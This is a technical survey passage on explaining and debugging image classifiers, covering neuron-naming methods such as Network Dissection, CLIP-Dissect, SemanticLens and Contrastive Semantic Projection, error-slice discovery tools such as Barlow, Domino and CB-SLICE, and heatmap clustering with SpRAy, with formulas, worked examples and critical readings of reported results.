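*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy example to show how a test can go wrong. In the example, a neuron is active only on pictures of pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the first three. Four possible names for the neuron score as follows.

| Name | Active images that fit the name | Images fitting the name that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
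|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

Perhaps the most common test is to show people the top-activating images and ask whether the name fits. This test measures only the score in the first column, where "animal" ties with "pet". A test that uses only images of the named concept measures the score in the second column, where "dog" and "cat" tie with "pet". Of the three scores, only the IoU is higher for the right name than for every other name.

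Oikarinen and colleagues then checked 18 scores on real networks. They took correct concept labels and either deleted half of them at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or added false ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases, but only five did. These included IoU and the plain correlation between a feature's activation and the concept's presence. The scores that failed included AUC, which measures how well the activation ranks images with the concept above images without it, and the difference in average activation between those two groups.

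### From hand-labelled pixels to CLIP

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of neurons using Broden, an image collection with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method marked the positions where the neuron's value was in its top 0.5% and computed the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked area and each concept. The neuron was named after the best-matching concept if their IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since a marked area and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels need to share only 77 of them.

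In a network that classifies scenes, human raters judged that 71% of the automatic names for interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer fit, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the representation, so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons. They then found matches for 80% fewer concepts, so the names do not fit just any direction.

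Network Dissection can't name anything that is missing from its labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaced the human labels with CLIP's judgement of how well each image fits each entry in a list of concepts:

$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j,$$

where $I_i$ is CLIP's representation of image $i$ and $T_j$ its representation of concept $j$. Column $j$ of $P$ thus records how well every image fits concept $j$. The neuron's activations on the same images form another column, and the neuron gets the name of the concept whose column is most similar. Adding a concept now means typing a few words, but the names can only be as good as CLIP's judgement.

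### SemanticLens step by step

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turn each neuron into a point in CLIP's space, so that an engineer can search a network much as one searches a photo library. They start with the images that activate the neuron most, usually 30. Because the neuron may respond to a small part of each image, they compute which pixels contributed to its activation and crop away the surroundings. CLIP then represents each crop $x_i$ as a vector $v_i$, and the average of the vectors stands for the neuron:

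$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i.$$

To search for a concept, the engineer types a text such as "watermark", which CLIP places in the same space. Each neuron's score is

$$s(\text{text}, \vartheta_k) - s(\text{empty text}, \vartheta_k),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The second term removes whatever similarity comes from the wording around the concept, such as "an image of". If a neuron's similarity is 0.29 to "an image of a watermark" and 0.22 to "an image of", for example, its score is 0.07.

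Automatic labelling is the same search with a long list of concepts. Each neuron gets the label with the highest score, or no label if that score is too low (below 0.025 in one experiment). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 146 of the last layer's 2,048 neurons were labelled "dog". A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. Earlier studies had found such neurons more or less by chance.

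The neurons without a label can be just as informative. Among the neurons that mattered for the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues had to inspect only the unlabelled ones by eye. Some of these responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to appear with oxen in ImageNet.

SemanticLens also measures whether a neuron has a clear theme. The *clarity* score is the average similarity between all pairs of crops:

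$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} s(v_i, v_j).$$

Three crops with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a clarity of 0.8. A second score is meant to identify neurons that mix several properties. It is 1 minus the similarity between two clusters of the crops, so a neuron that responds to both gulls and rulers should score high. In studies with paid online participants, the computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. In one of the studies, the researchers discarded 49 of 108 sets of answers as unreliable, so the correlation reflects the judgements of fairly careful participants.

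The search and the unlabelled neurons are stronger arguments for SemanticLens than the accuracy of its labels. To test each label, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 artificial images of it and measured how strongly the neuron responded to them, relative to its responses to all the other labels. They compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and with INVERT, a method that needs labelled images, on five networks and three lists of concepts. SemanticLens came first in 4 of the 15 comparisons, all on a list made up largely of object parts, where cropping probably helps. On the broader Broden list, it scored below CLIP-Dissect on all five networks.

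### The cat in the carton

Top-activating images can all share something that has nothing to do with the feature. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If pictures of cartons often include cats, a method that looks only at the top images may name the neuron "cat". Its clarity would be high, and looking at more top images would only show more cats. The engineer needs a picture of a cat without a carton, which does not activate the neuron.

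Bouanani and colleagues find such pictures automatically. For each top image, they search the images that activate the neuron less than average and take the one most similar to it, as measured by CLIP. These contrasting images help in two ways, first in proposing names. A vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, receives both sets and suggests what is present in the first and absent from the second. When prompted for three names for each of 200 SAE features, the models produced an average of 529 different names with contrasting images and 390 without.

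The second is in choosing among the names. Let $\phi^+$ be CLIP's representation of a top image and $\phi^-$ that of its contrasting partner, both scaled to length 1. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) subtracts what the two share:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,(\phi^+ \cdot \phi^-)\,\phi^-,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. In a simplified space with one axis for "spider" and one for "spider web", let the top image be (0.8, 0.6) and its partner, a spider without a web, (1, 0). The top image is closer to "spider". With $\gamma = 1$, CSP computes (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and only the web remains. One of the SAE features in the study behaved like this. Other methods gave it names such as "spider" and "garden spider", CSP named it "spider web", and one of its strongest images did show a web with no spider.

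To measure the gain, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each name and computed the feature's average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. For ResNet-50, names from SemanticLens scored 28.2%, those from CLIP-Dissect 31.1% and those from CSP 34.4%. When the methods could also choose from names that the vision-language model had proposed with contrasting images, the scores rose to 34.1%, 38.9% and 41.2%. Across two ResNets and two SAEs, CSP's relative gain averaged 14% over SemanticLens and 6% over CLIP-Dissect.

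However, this test uses only images of the named concept, so it can give a high score to a name that is too narrow, as can the second column of the pet table. Correlation on real images is a safer measure, and on it CSP scored only slightly higher than SemanticLens (24.2% against 23.3% with the basic list of names). Linear Explanations, an earlier method that fits names to the feature's whole range of activations, scored higher than both, at 27.6%.

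CSP can also subtract too much. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of the animal content, so the best match was "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the name was "African elephant".

The same problem was worse in images of skin lesions, which all look much alike. Bouanani and colleagues used such images to name 64 SAE features of a CLIP model for dermatology. The top images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction would shrink a vector of length 1 to 0.28. The table gives the correlation, in percent, between each feature's activation and its name, first when the only possible names were the dataset's eight diagnoses and then when a language model proposed names from the images.

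| Method | Diagnoses only | With names from top images | With names from top and contrasting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| CSP, full subtraction | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, half subtraction | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |

Bouanani and colleagues report an average gain of 35% from the names in the last column, but most of it comes from the two versions of CSP, which had low scores to begin with. The best result, 25.3%, is 2.4 points above CLIP-Dissect, and both figures have standard errors of about 2.2 points. Contrasting images improved the proposed names for every method. It is much less certain, with 64 features, whether CSP is also the best way to choose among the proposed names.

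None of these methods estimates how uncertain its names are. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does so by repeating the naming on many resampled sets of images. This produces a set of possible names for each neuron, with a statistical guarantee on how likely the set is to include the right one. An engineer who saw both "spider" and "spider web" in a set would know to look at the neuron again.

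### Which features people can understand

Some features may have no good name, however careful the method. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) compared how well people understood the features of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are *supervised*, meaning they learned from labelled images. The other four are *foundation models*, which engineers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The researchers trained an SAE on each model's last layer and chose the features that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet pictures.

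Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active in each, and an artificial image designed to activate it. In one test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and were scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for agreement between participants and for plausibility, meaning their similarity in CLIP's embedding space to the patches that activated the feature (0.19 is chance). They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

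| Model | Locating the feature | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on locating, plausibility and agreement. The gap in locating features was about 6 points for CLIP and DINOv3 and about 15 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. An engineer should therefore test a feature's name even when its meaning seems obvious.

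The best predictor of these scores was *locality*, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. Its rank correlations with the three measures were between 0.82 and 0.99. This may make debugging harder, because if the pattern also holds for individual features within a model, a colour cast or forest background that fills most of the picture will be harder to name than a copyright tag. Models also did better if the broad similarities in their representations matched people's judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. That correlation was about 0.85 on one dataset, but lower and not statistically significant on another.

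Accuracy on ImageNet and two other tasks did not significantly predict how well people understood the features, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But six models are too few to settle this. Every correlation for classification and for dividing a scene into its parts was negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so there could still be a trade-off.

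### How a wrong name misdirects a repair

Several methods used the top images of one skin-lesion feature to name it "trichoscopic close-up", a magnified picture of the kind dermatologists take of hair and scalp. Its top images do look like that, but so do the contrasting images, on which the feature is weak. The type of picture therefore can't be what activates it. CSP, which also used the contrasting images, named it "longitudinal nail streaks", which are lines that run along a nail.

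Suppose a melanoma classifier relied on this feature. An engineer who trusted the first name would conclude that the classifier was diagnosing cancer from the type of photograph, a typical spurious feature, and would remove the feature. The classifier would then lose a useful clue, since a dark streak along a nail can be a sign of melanoma. If few of the test images showed nails, overall accuracy would hardly change, and the engineer might not notice the damage. If the engineer retrained the classifier instead, they might waste time collecting pictures taken with other techniques to fix a fault the classifier didn't have.

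The second name could be wrong too, because no dermatologist checked it. The engineer could test it directly by running the network on close-ups with and without streaks, and on ordinary photographs of streaked nails. If the feature is active on the streaks in both kinds of picture and inactive on close-ups without streaks, the engineer has good reason to leave it unchanged.

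## Tracing known errors to internal features

If the validation set contains misclassified images, the engineer can start from the errors. They need to find out what the failing images have in common, and then which internal feature led the network to the wrong answer. An *error slice* is a set of images that share a describable property and have an unusually high error rate. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) writes the condition as

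$$e(S_{y,\text{with}}) \gg e(S_{y,\text{without}}),$$

where $e$ is the share of misclassified images, and the two sets contain the images of class $y$ with and without the property. The ordinary Waterbirds network from the first section misclassified 27.1% of waterbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water, so "land in the background" marks an error slice. That comparison needs background labels. Most of the methods below try to find both the slice and its description without them.

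### Decision trees on another network's features

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method called Barlow. It takes its features from a *robust* network, which is trained to keep its answer even under the most harmful small changes to the pixels. Such networks have features that are easier to visualise. For one class at a time, Barlow picks the 20 features that are most informative about whether the network being debugged makes a mistake. It then fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is this feature below 0.36?", to separate the failures from the successes.

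A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's purse images. Barlow found a feature that appeared to respond to buckles. Purse images that activated it only weakly had an error rate of 41.8% and accounted for 64% of the errors, which implies an error rate of about 21% for the other purses. Similarly, among images that the network classified as Rhodesian Ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the classification was wrong for 31.8% of those that only weakly activated a "dog collar" feature, compared with 20.9% overall.

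The two cases may need different repairs. A collar has nothing to do with the breed, whereas a buckle is part of many purses and the network just relies on it too much. An engineer using Barlow has to judge which kind of error each one is.

For 59.6% of the 1,000 classes, a single question was enough to isolate a set of images that contained at least a fifth of the class's errors and had an error rate more than ten percentage points above the class average. With up to three questions in a row, this rose to 90.0% of classes.

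Singla and colleagues also tested whether people could use the results. They showed 1,200 feature visualisations to 312 online workers, who on average found more than 800 of them fairly easy to describe and were fairly confident in their descriptions. Their confidence is weak evidence that the descriptions were right, since Colin and colleagues later found that people were most confident about the features they were worst at locating. In a second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two groups of failures. All of them could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could do so for both. One noticed that seat belt classification depended on what looked like "a hair detector".

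The practitioners were debugging the robust network, which was also the source of the features. When Barlow debugs an ordinary network, the features come from a different network, and Singla and colleagues advise treating them as attributes of the images. The tree also finds only correlations. For example, purses without buckles might mostly be soft cloth bags, which could be hard to recognise for other reasons.

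### Separating right from wrong answers in CLIP's space

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a single linear boundary instead of a tree. They take CLIP's representation $x$ of each validation image in a class and fit a linear classifier to predict whether the debugged network gets the image right:

$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is positive for "right" and negative for "wrong". The vector $w$ resembles a concept activation vector, except that the two piles of images are the network's successes and its failures.

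Because CLIP places texts in the same space, the method can also caption the failures. It subtracts the representation of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a specific one, such as "a photo of a man who has a smile", and scales the difference to length 1. The specific caption with the lowest value of $h$ describes the hard images.

For one test, Jain and colleagues trained a network to distinguish old from young faces in CelebA. They chose the training images so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. The network was over 90% accurate on the two common groups but only 54% on old women and 57% on young men. These hard groups made up a third of the data but 89% of the images that the linear classifier flagged as likely errors. The validation set contained equal numbers from all four groups, which requires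 group labels to arrange, but the method also identified gender when the validation set was as skewed as the training set.

The method also worked when a class had too few examples of one subclass. Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the images of one subclass from each of the 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100, for instance most of the beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption for the underrepresented subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes.

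The results on chest X-rays are less clear. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the method mostly flagged X-rays taken from front to back, a view hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 38% of the images and 60% of those flagged. But they also made up 55% of the network's mistakes, so someone who looked through the mistakes directly would have found nearly the same proportion.

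*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clusters images that lie close together in CLIP's space and have similar true labels and predictions, then finds text that matches each cluster. It can therefore find several error slices in one class, whereas Jain and colleagues' method uses a boundary and finds one direction.

Later studies often use Domino as a baseline, partly because it came with a large test. Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 cases with known error slices in photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. The slices came from rare subclasses, spurious correlations or wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and generated the slice's exact name in 35% of cases.

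### Descriptions of the images or of the network?

These methods usually use only the answers of the network being debugged. The features that group and describe the errors come from CLIP or a robust network. "Birds on a lake" may accurately describe the failing images even if the network failed because the birds were small or pale against the water. Konforti and colleagues object that such explanations are only indirectly related to the source of the errors.

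The other model can add its own mistakes. For a slice of misclassified women from CelebA, Domino attributed the errors to "man", and Bias-to-Text, which extracts keywords from automatic captions, attributed them to "native". *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) notes that CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin, so a method that relies on CLIP could easily miss or misdescribe errors related to skin tone.

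Researchers still use such spaces. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the class's average representation from that of each image, so that the clusters reflect the surroundings more than the main object. A generative model then describes each cluster, in one case as "furniture, lying down and indoors".

Jain and colleagues also looked for error slices in the debugged network's own representation of the CelebA faces, but found that the linear classifier mostly reproduced the network's confidence in its answers. It also labelled every training image as easy, even in the hard groups. The network had fitted the training data perfectly, so it had probably memorised the few old women there and represented them differently from old women in new photographs. A method that works inside the network needs a way to tell which of the network's features affect the answer.

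### CB-SLICE

CB-SLICE avoids this problem by debugging a concept bottleneck model (CBM), whose answer depends only on its predicted concepts. The same concepts can therefore describe an error and show how it arose. The method starts from the misclassified validation images and has four steps.

**Choosing the concepts.** For each image and each concept $i$, CB-SLICE computes how much the predicted class probabilities $\hat{y}$ would change if someone set the concept to 0 or to 1:

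$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}).$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The method averages $T_i$ over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

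Suppose a CBM gives a landbird an 80% probability of being a waterbird, and this would drop to 30% without the concept "medium size". The divergence is

$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58.$$

Konforti and colleagues train the last layer on concepts rounded to 0 or 1, so setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing. The score is therefore 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23 if $\hat{c}_i = 0.6$, but only 0.006 if $\hat{c}_i = 0.99$. The score is highest for influential concepts that the encoder was unsure about, so the method could overlook a concept that the encoder predicted confidently but incorrectly.

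**Clustering the errors.** CB-SLICE converts each remaining concept's probability to a logit, $\ln(\hat{c}/(1-\hat{c}))$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the misclassified images. Two extra loss terms favor clusters whose images share both their true and their predicted concepts, and therefore involve the same mistakes.

To name a slice, the method changes each concept again, this time measuring how much the change alters an image's probability of belonging to that slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords. The method also marks each keyword with whether the model predicted the concept to be present and whether that prediction was correct.

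A slice ranks higher if the model gives the same wrong answer for most of its images and the images have similar concept values. The ranking penalizes very small slices.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known failing groups. In Waterbirds, they are birds on mismatched backgrounds. In CelebA, where the task is to predict sex, they are women with heavy makeup and blond men. In MetaShift, they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, they are pairs of 2s and pairs of 1s not coloured red, both of which are rare in training.

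For each method, the table gives precision at 10, the percentage of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice that belong to the failing group. It also gives purity, the same percentage for the whole slice. The debugged model is a CBM whose encoder and last layer were trained one after the other.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means: clusters without using the errors | 11 / 3 | 17 / 13 | 21 / 16 | 5 / 8 |
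| Spotlight: looks for dense regions of high loss | 5 / 4 | 0 / 9 | 20 / 10 | 5 / 1 |
| GEORGE: clusters each class in the model's representation | 22 / 13 | 49 / 17 | 83 / 69 | 17 / 9 |
| HiBug2: checks combinations of up to three concepts | 20 / 25 | 55 / 51 | 60 / 49 | 50 / 56 |
| Domino | 72 / 17 | 63 / 45 | 70 / 51 | 44 / 20 |
| CB-SLICE | 78 / 70 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 76 | 95 / 90 |

CB-SLICE has the best precision on three datasets and ties with GEORGE on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, it beats Domino by a small margin in precision but a very large one in purity. Part of the purity lead comes from clustering only the misclassified images. Each failing group makes up, on average, about 3% of the Waterbirds validation images but about 22% of the errors, based on the group accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report. A random slice of all images would have a purity of about 3%, which is what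 K-means achieved, and a random slice of the errors would have a purity of about 22%. CB-SLICE's 70% is far above both, but Domino would probably also score higher if it used only the errors.

The method can also trace errors to concepts other than the background. In one Waterbirds slice, the CBM had classified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of birds labeled medium-sized are waterbirds, and nearly 100% of those on a lake are. The water can't be the whole explanation, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. However, the method doesn't show why the CBM predicted the wrong size. If the encoder had inferred size partly from the lake, the background would still be the underlying cause.

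CB-SLICE requires a lot of labelling. For Waterbirds, it used 112 concepts for the bird and four for the background. With the background labels alone, an engineer could have calculated the accuracy of every group and found the two failing ones. The method is more useful for finding combinations of concepts that nobody thought to check, but only if its concept list includes the right ones. For MetaShift, most of the concept labels came from CLIP, so errors in CLIP could affect the explanations.

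A CBM explains only its own decisions, and this general drawback is serious here. An ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 47.7% for the CBM in the table, and 76.0% of the dogs indoors, compared with 48.0%. Some of the errors that CB-SLICE explains may therefore exist only because a CBM replaced the original network.

In some slices, all the keyword concepts were correct but the predicted class was still wrong. The MNIST-Sum model, for example, recognised both digits in pictures of 2 and 2 but gave the sum as 5. The fault was in the last layer, which had been trained on too few such pairs.

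### Encoder or last layer?

An ordinary network has no named concepts to reveal which part failed. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, offers a test that uses CLIP for comparison. They fit a linear map that takes the network's representation $z$ as close as possible to CLIP's representation of the same image:

$$r(z) = Mz + d.$$

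The test applies to images that the network misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly. CLIP classifies $r(z)$ by comparing it with texts such as "an image of a truck". If the result is wrong, the network's representation has probably lost or distorted the necessary information, so the method attributes the error to the encoder. If the result is right, the representation contained the information, and the method attributes the error to the last layer, or head.

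The case study uses RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly. The test attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. For one picture of a ship, CLIP classified the mapped representation as "frog", which suggests an encoder fault. For another, CLIP classified the mapped representation as "ship" although the network had classified the image as "dog", which suggests a fault in the head.

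To check the test, Hu and colleagues damaged the network. When they randomised a few weights throughout the encoder, the test attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder, and when they did the same in the head, it attributed 98% to the head. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. Some of the 84 errors attributed to the head may therefore have started in the encoder.

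*Semantic heatmaps* are meant to show which concepts were involved. Each cell, such as "wheels > tail", gives the share of images whose mapped representation is closer to the first concept than to the second. With 18 concepts, the grid has 324 cells. The engineer makes one heatmap for correctly classified trucks and another for misclassified ones, then subtracts one from the other. Large differences mark concepts that the network may represent badly.

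The average difference was 0.115 for trucks with encoder errors and 0.077 for those with head errors. Many of the largest differences in the encoder group involved wheels or text. Hu and colleagues interpret the higher average for encoder errors as support for the test, since a faulty encoder should distort more concepts than a faulty head. But the comparison includes just 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. Each of the 8 images changes a cell by 12.5 percentage points, and chance alone would make the average difference in the smaller group about 1.3 times as large, compared with the observed ratio of 1.5.

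They also used the heatmaps to detect misclassified images while the network was running. They give an accuracy of about 80% in the introduction, but in the overall results the method caught only 16.3% of misclassifications and wrongly flagged 4.9% of correct answers. Detection rates for single classes were 50–100%, but each class had only about four errors in the test.

### Predicting errors from sparse features

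*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts errors more successfully, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It debugs CLIP itself, which classifies images by matching them to class names. The SAE rewrites each patch's representation near the end of CLIP's image encoder as 49,152 features. FailSAE averages each feature over the image, keeps the 300 most active, and passes them to a small network that chooses between four categories: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary image, an error on a corrupted image, and an error caused by an attack (a deliberate change to the image that misleads the model).

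The SAE first learns to reconstruct CLIP's representations. The small network then learns to predict failures from the SAE's features, and finally both train together. The table gives results in percent.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four categories | 88.0 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| Average of the four categories, each counted equally | 66.3 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| Accuracy, right or wrong only | 92.4 | 82.9 | 80.5 |
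| Best earlier method, right or wrong only | 90.1 | 82.1 | 79.4 |
| Four categories, without an SAE | 80.7 | 68.7 | 63.5 |

FailSAE is one or two points more accurate at telling right from wrong answers than SuperMentor, the best earlier method in the comparison. The second row shows that overall accuracy overstates FailSAE's performance, especially on CIFAR-10, because it does less well on the rarer categories. The SAE itself clearly helps, as accuracy is 7 to 10 points lower when the small network uses CLIP's representations directly.

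However, a feature can predict errors without explaining them. For example, a feature that responds to blur could predict errors well because blurred pictures are hard to classify, even if CLIP doesn't treat blur as evidence for any class. A spurious feature can even predict correct answers, as a copyright tag would have done for the Fisher vector model on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures.

Ma and colleagues look for explanations by comparing the 1,000 features that are most often active in each category. For correct answers, 703 were specific to certain classes, and the rest were ambiguous or related to style. For errors on ordinary images, only 586 were class-specific. This plausibly describes what happens when CLIP fails, but it is a correlation that would fit almost any cause. An unusual or unclear picture of a truck would activate fewer truck features whether or not CLIP was relying on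 a shortcut.

The final training stage further complicates the interpretation because it rewarded features that help to predict errors, and CLIP may not use those features in its own classification. This training made the features more class-specific. Among the most strongly active 1%, the share that people judged to show a consistent class rose from 23.8% to 44.1%. But the SAE's reconstruction error rose by about a quarter.

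Changing the image or the features gives better evidence. To correct errors caused by misleading patches pasted onto images, Ma and colleagues slid a mask across each image until FailSAE predicted with high confidence that CLIP would classify it correctly. CLIP then classified the masked image again, which corrected 81.2% of these errors on ImageNet. They also took a picture of a truck that CLIP had classified as an automobile and set the features associated with "automobile" to zero, after which CLIP classified it as a truck. They show this for only one image, and removing automobile features would lower the score for "automobile" regardless of what had caused the mistake.

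## Searching for unwanted features before errors are known

The methods in the previous section all start from misclassified images. But a network that relies on a spurious feature may not misclassify any validation images, because they usually contain the same spurious feature as the training images.

Some bugs are even harder to find because the images that would expose them don't belong to any class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) showed that ImageNet classifiers label pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird" even when there is no hummingbird. "Bird feeder" isn't one of the 1,000 classes, so there is no reason to include empty feeders in the test set. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* if it alone is enough to trigger the class. Such a feature does cause test errors if two classes share it. For example, jets of water appear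 with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers mistake many fountains for fireboats.

When no errors are known yet, the engineer has to examine how the network reaches its correct answers. This requires narrowing thousands of images and features down to few enough for a person to check.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues used *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) on PASCAL VOC to cluster the heatmaps of each class, so that each cluster reflects a different way of reaching the same answer.

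SpRAy first computes a heatmap, or relevance map, for every image of the class. It passes the class score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its share of the score, $R_j$, among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

If a neuron's share is 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel values add up to the class score.

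The second step shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it more reliable. The third measures how similar they are. Delzer and Bender give one common formula for heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. The setting $\sigma$ determines how quickly the similarity falls.

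*Spectral clustering* then groups heatmaps that are similar to each other but not to the rest. It computes the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of $L$ indicate the number of groups, and its eigenvectors indicate which heatmaps belong together.

For example, two of four heatmaps might highlight a horse and the other two a copyright tag, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs. Each heatmap's similarities to the other three then sum to 1, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large jump after the second value, called an *eigengap*, indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.2 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the horse heatmaps from the tag heatmaps. With real data, an ordinary clustering algorithm forms the groups from the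 first few eigenvectors.

Finally, a person looks at images and heatmaps from each group and judges whether the network's answers had a sound basis. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

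The deep neural network had not used the tag, but SpRAy found a different fault in it. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

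Someone still had to compare the eigenvalues of every class, which is feasible for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automated this step by scoring how cleanly each class's clusters separate. The score compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over several ways of clustering. An engineer can then inspect the highest-scoring classes first.

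Pixel heatmaps can't easily distinguish a colour cast from a background texture, because both cover the same part of the picture. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend computing relevance at a later layer, where different neurons may respond to the two. In a simple test, they coloured half of the handwritten 0s red and left the remaining 0s and all other digits white. SpRAy produced two clear clusters, one for 0s that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. It worked less well on more complex features and very small minority groups.

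SpRAy depends on differences within a class. If every horse picture had a tag in the same corner, the heatmaps might form a single cluster, and the score from Anders and colleagues would place the class near the bottom of the list. The heatmaps would still show the highlighted corner, but someone relying on the ranking would have no reason to inspect them.

### An audit of a melanoma classifier

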